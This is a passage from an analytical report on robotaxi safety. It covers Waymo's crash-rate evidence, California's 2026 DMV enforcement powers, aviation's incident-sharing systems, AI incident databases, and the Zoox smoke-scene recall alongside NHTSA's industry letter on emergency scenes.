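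The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers is fairly strong. In 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who worked for Waymo, published a peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million driverless miles. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. In another study, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found two insurance claims for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles, compared with an expected 26 for human drivers.

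NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that by December 2025, Waymo was claiming 91% fewer serious-injury crashes. It adds that independent analyses by Ars Technica and Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer. The two analyses may not be independent of each other, because Understanding AI's founder has also written about Waymo's crash record for Ars Technica. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, based on the newspaper's own analysis of federal data. Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles nevertheless tripled in a year because the company put more of them on the road.

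These comparisons provide much less evidence about deaths. Koopman (2023) estimated that proving robotaxis save lives would take more than 100 million miles of driving. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate was lower. The death rate on city streets differs from the national average, so the distance needed there could be longer or shorter.

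The averages also describe earlier software and, to some extent, different roads. Kusano and colleagues' data ended in January 2025, before the release that caused the school-bus regression and before Waymo opened its freeway service to the public. Koopman similarly argues that if the school-bus failures were new, Waymo's earlier safe miles came from different software and did not predict how the new version would behave.

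Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at obeying school-bus rules, while Waymo claims its updated cars were better. Both claims are uncertain without a count of how often the cars encountered a stopped school bus. Koopman could be right about school buses even if Waymo is right about crashes overall.

They disagree about whether a good average safety record excuses a known and repeated fault. Koopman (2024) calls a better overall record than human drivers "only a starting point" and adds that companies should avoid transferring risk to vulnerable people. A child getting off a school bus, for example, has not chosen to ride in a robotaxi and does not directly benefit from the trip. Someone who cares only about total injuries would answer that other children are alive because fewer people are driving.

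In the worked example, the fleet prevents 18 serious crashes a year and the fault causes 2.4. That is a good reason to keep most of the fleet running, but it doesn't justify leaving the cars on freeways, since taking them off would prevent those 2.4 crashes and lead to only 1.8 others. The fleet's overall benefit justifies accepting a known fault only if nothing less harmful than halting the fleet would avoid it. Where the maker can't identify the dangerous situation in advance, as with Atlanta's flash floods, the choice may be between accepting the fault and stopping the service in a whole city.

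### What regulators can do

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits that driverless cars need in the state. It gained a wider range of powers under rules it adopted in April 2026. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the rules, and *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026), by the law firm Covington, describes the legal details.

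| Power | When officials can use it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of noncompliance | A police officer observes an alleged traffic violation | The maker has to respond within 72 hours |
| Preliminary information notice | The DMV has questions about violations or risky behaviour | The maker has to supply the information |
| Emergency geofencing | Local officials need an emergency area clear | The maker has to direct its cars to leave within two minutes |
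| Targeted restriction | Public safety requires it | Limits on fleet size, location, speed or weather |
| Suspension or revocation of a permit | The cars pose an unreasonable risk or an imminent hazard | The company loses permission to test or operate |

Police have been able to issue the notices since 1 July 2026. A notice is similar to a traffic ticket, and is useful for preventing recurrence because it creates an official record of acts that did not end in a crash. newmobility.news reports that repeated or unresolved violations can lead to operating restrictions or a ban. This is close to Koopman's points system, except that the DMV decides case by case. Covington notes that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk", so a company can't know in advance how many violations would lead to restrictions or a ban.

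The DMV's freeway ban on Waymo is an example of a targeted restriction. Waymo's cars, including more than 1,000 in Los Angeles, could still operate on surface streets. CBS News reports that Waymo planned to continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel, which would let it gather evidence without exposing road workers to an unsupervised car. The DMV has not published any criterion for ending the ban, such as a number of clean encounters.

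Regulators can also disagree about when a correction is good enough. A California State Assembly paper describes a crash involving Pony.ai, another self-driving company. The software mistook a tiny rounding difference for a location error and switched off the automated driving system, and the car hit barriers in the road. NHTSA accepted Pony.ai's correction as sufficient for the three affected vehicles. The DMV, which had suspended the company's permit, reinstated it but required a safety driver.

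NHTSA doesn't license robotaxi fleets, so it has no permits to suspend. Suspension is also an imprecise response to driving errors. Cruise lost its driverless permits in 2023 partly because of how it had disclosed a crash. Most countries have no body that licenses fleets of household or factory robots, so an authority would usually have to rely on a product recall or an order to a particular workplace.

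### How aviation shares its failures

Halting one maker's robots protects people from them, but it doesn't help the users of another maker's robots that would fail in the same situation unless that maker finds out what happened.

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding an ambiguous chart and the controller's clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but it had no established way to pass the warning to TWA's.

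The accident helped persuade the FAA to set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send in confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses. NASA removes identifying details, publishes the accounts in a searchable database and sends alerts about hazards. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA, although crimes and accidents are excluded. NASA's independence matters because pilots might not report their mistakes to the FAA, which can suspend their licences.

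An international agreement commits countries to investigating serious aviation accidents to prevent future ones, not to assign blame. The resulting public reports describe causes in far more detail than a typical robotaxi recall, so other airlines and manufacturers can check whether they have the same weakness.

Even in aviation, an incomplete report can be fatal. Indonesia's investigators found that the crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had not recorded all the symptoms of the fault or the procedure they used to overcome it, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew knew how they had done it.

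### Incident databases for AI

McGregor (2021) proposed a similar shared record of failures for AI in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*. He argued that companies kept making the same mistakes because nobody collected their failures. His paper introduced the AI Incident Database, which groups press articles and other reports by incident and lets anyone search them. It held more than 1,000 reports at the time. An engineer designing a delivery robot could look up earlier collisions with pedestrians and write tests based on them.

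A database of public reports will include a humanoid that kicked a child on video, but probably not one that made the same kick in an empty warehouse. It will usually lack the sensor data and software version, because press reports rarely include them. Its counts also don't measure how often a kind of failure happens, because some incidents attract far more coverage than others.

Automated summaries can add errors. *Zoox Recalls Self-Driving Cars After Smoke Detection Failure at Emergency Scene* (2026) is an entry in an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its AI-generated summary describes a Zoox robotaxi as "impeding first responders" and places the recall after regulatory concerns about such interference. Zoox's filings mention impeding first responders only as a risk, and their dates show that the company decided on the recall before NHTSA publicly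 warned the industry.

### The Zoox smoke recall and NHTSA's call to the industry

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi came upon heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. No cones blocked the road. The car drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. First responders then placed cones across two of the three lanes.

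Nobody was hurt, and Zoox reported no collision. NHTSA's general order on crash reporting does not cover such an event, but the federal exemption programme Zoox operates under required it to notify the agency, which it did on 25 June. Making broader reporting a condition of an exemption is one way to learn about dangerous acts before they injure anyone.

Zoox searched its records and found no similar event. Its safety committee decided on 7 July to issue a recall, and the company told NHTSA the next day that it had strengthened its existing measures for keeping cars away from active fires. On 15 July, 25 days after the incident, it released new software to all 105 vehicles, according to its updated report to NHTSA. It may take a long time to find out whether the correction works, because only one such event is known.

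On 8 July, the day of Zoox's first filing, NHTSA (2026) sent its letter about emergency scenes to all developers of driverless cars. The agency had documented cars that drove into such scenes, got in the way, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or cones. It called the failures a functional insufficiency, the term from ISO 21448, and rejected the idea that they were rare "edge cases". It told developers to concentrate on the problem and said it would arrange meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

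In the letter, NHTSA warned every developer about a kind of failure that some may not yet have had, but it named no companies and described no incident in enough detail for an engineer to recreate it. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the letter had no binding deliverables, deadlines or penalties. A bill from Representative Kevin Mullin, supported by San Francisco's mayor, fire chief and police chief, would add all three. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* says the agency has also begun work on performance standards for automated vehicles and on new safety guidance.

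Zoox's filings are more useful to an engineer than the letter in one respect, because they describe a specific scene with thick smoke, an active fire and no cones. Another maker could rebuild that scene in simulation and on a test track. However, Zoox left the section on the cause blank in both filings, so other makers can't tell whether its sensors didn't detect the smoke, its software failed to recognise it, or its planner had no suitable response.

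### Obstacles to sharing

Companies have commercial reasons to withhold such details. A precise account of a failure may reveal how the software works, and a company that spent millions of dollars finding a weakness may not want to tell its competitors what it found. But makers could share a good deal without revealing any code. For the flooded roads, a useful description would include the depth of the water, the light, and the car's speed and actions. It could leave out the neural network's parameters, which would be of little use to a maker with different sensors.

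Another compromise is to have outside experts review safety cases in confidence. When California proposed to let such experts help it assess safety cases, companies objected that their secrets might leak. According to Covington, the DMV answered that contracts would require the experts to keep the information confidential. The experts could then spot the same weakness in two companies' submissions but be unable to warn the second company unless their contracts allowed it.

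Fear of lawsuits also discourages candour, since an injured person's lawyer could use a frank internal report to show that the company knew about a fault. American law limits this risk in two ways. Courts can't admit the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in claims for damages, although they can admit some of its factual material. Claimants also generally can't use a company's later improvements to a product to prove that the old version was defective. Neither rule protects everything an engineer writes in an email, so a company may still avoid discussing possible faults in writing.

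Publishing a lesson doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. NHTSA has not responded acceptably to several NTSB recommendations on automated vehicles. Koopman thinks such recommendations are still worth making because they record what the industry ought to do, and a company that ignores one will find it harder to claim later that it could not have known.

### Whether sharing reduces recurrence

The best evidence again comes from aviation. In the late 1990s, American airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to study accidents together and agree on remedies. The team reports that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It is hard to tell how much of that fall came from sharing, because aircraft, training and air traffic control were improving at the same time, and there was no comparable group of airlines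 that did not share.

The TWA accident shows more clearly how sharing helps. It led to the reporting system, and the shared account of the accident helped convince the FAA to require devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. These devices directly prevented crashes of working aircraft into terrain, which became much rarer in the following decades.

No comparable results exist for learned robots. To measure the effect of the Zoox recall, researchers would need to know how often other makers' cars encountered smoke before and after July 2026 and what the cars did each time. NHTSA has not published such figures. In November, Waymo recalled its cars after a collision because of how they responded to officers directing traffic, and one of its cars tried to pass a police roadblock on a freeway. Both cases involved police controlling traffic by hand, a problem close to the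 one NHTSA had raised in its letter four months earlier.
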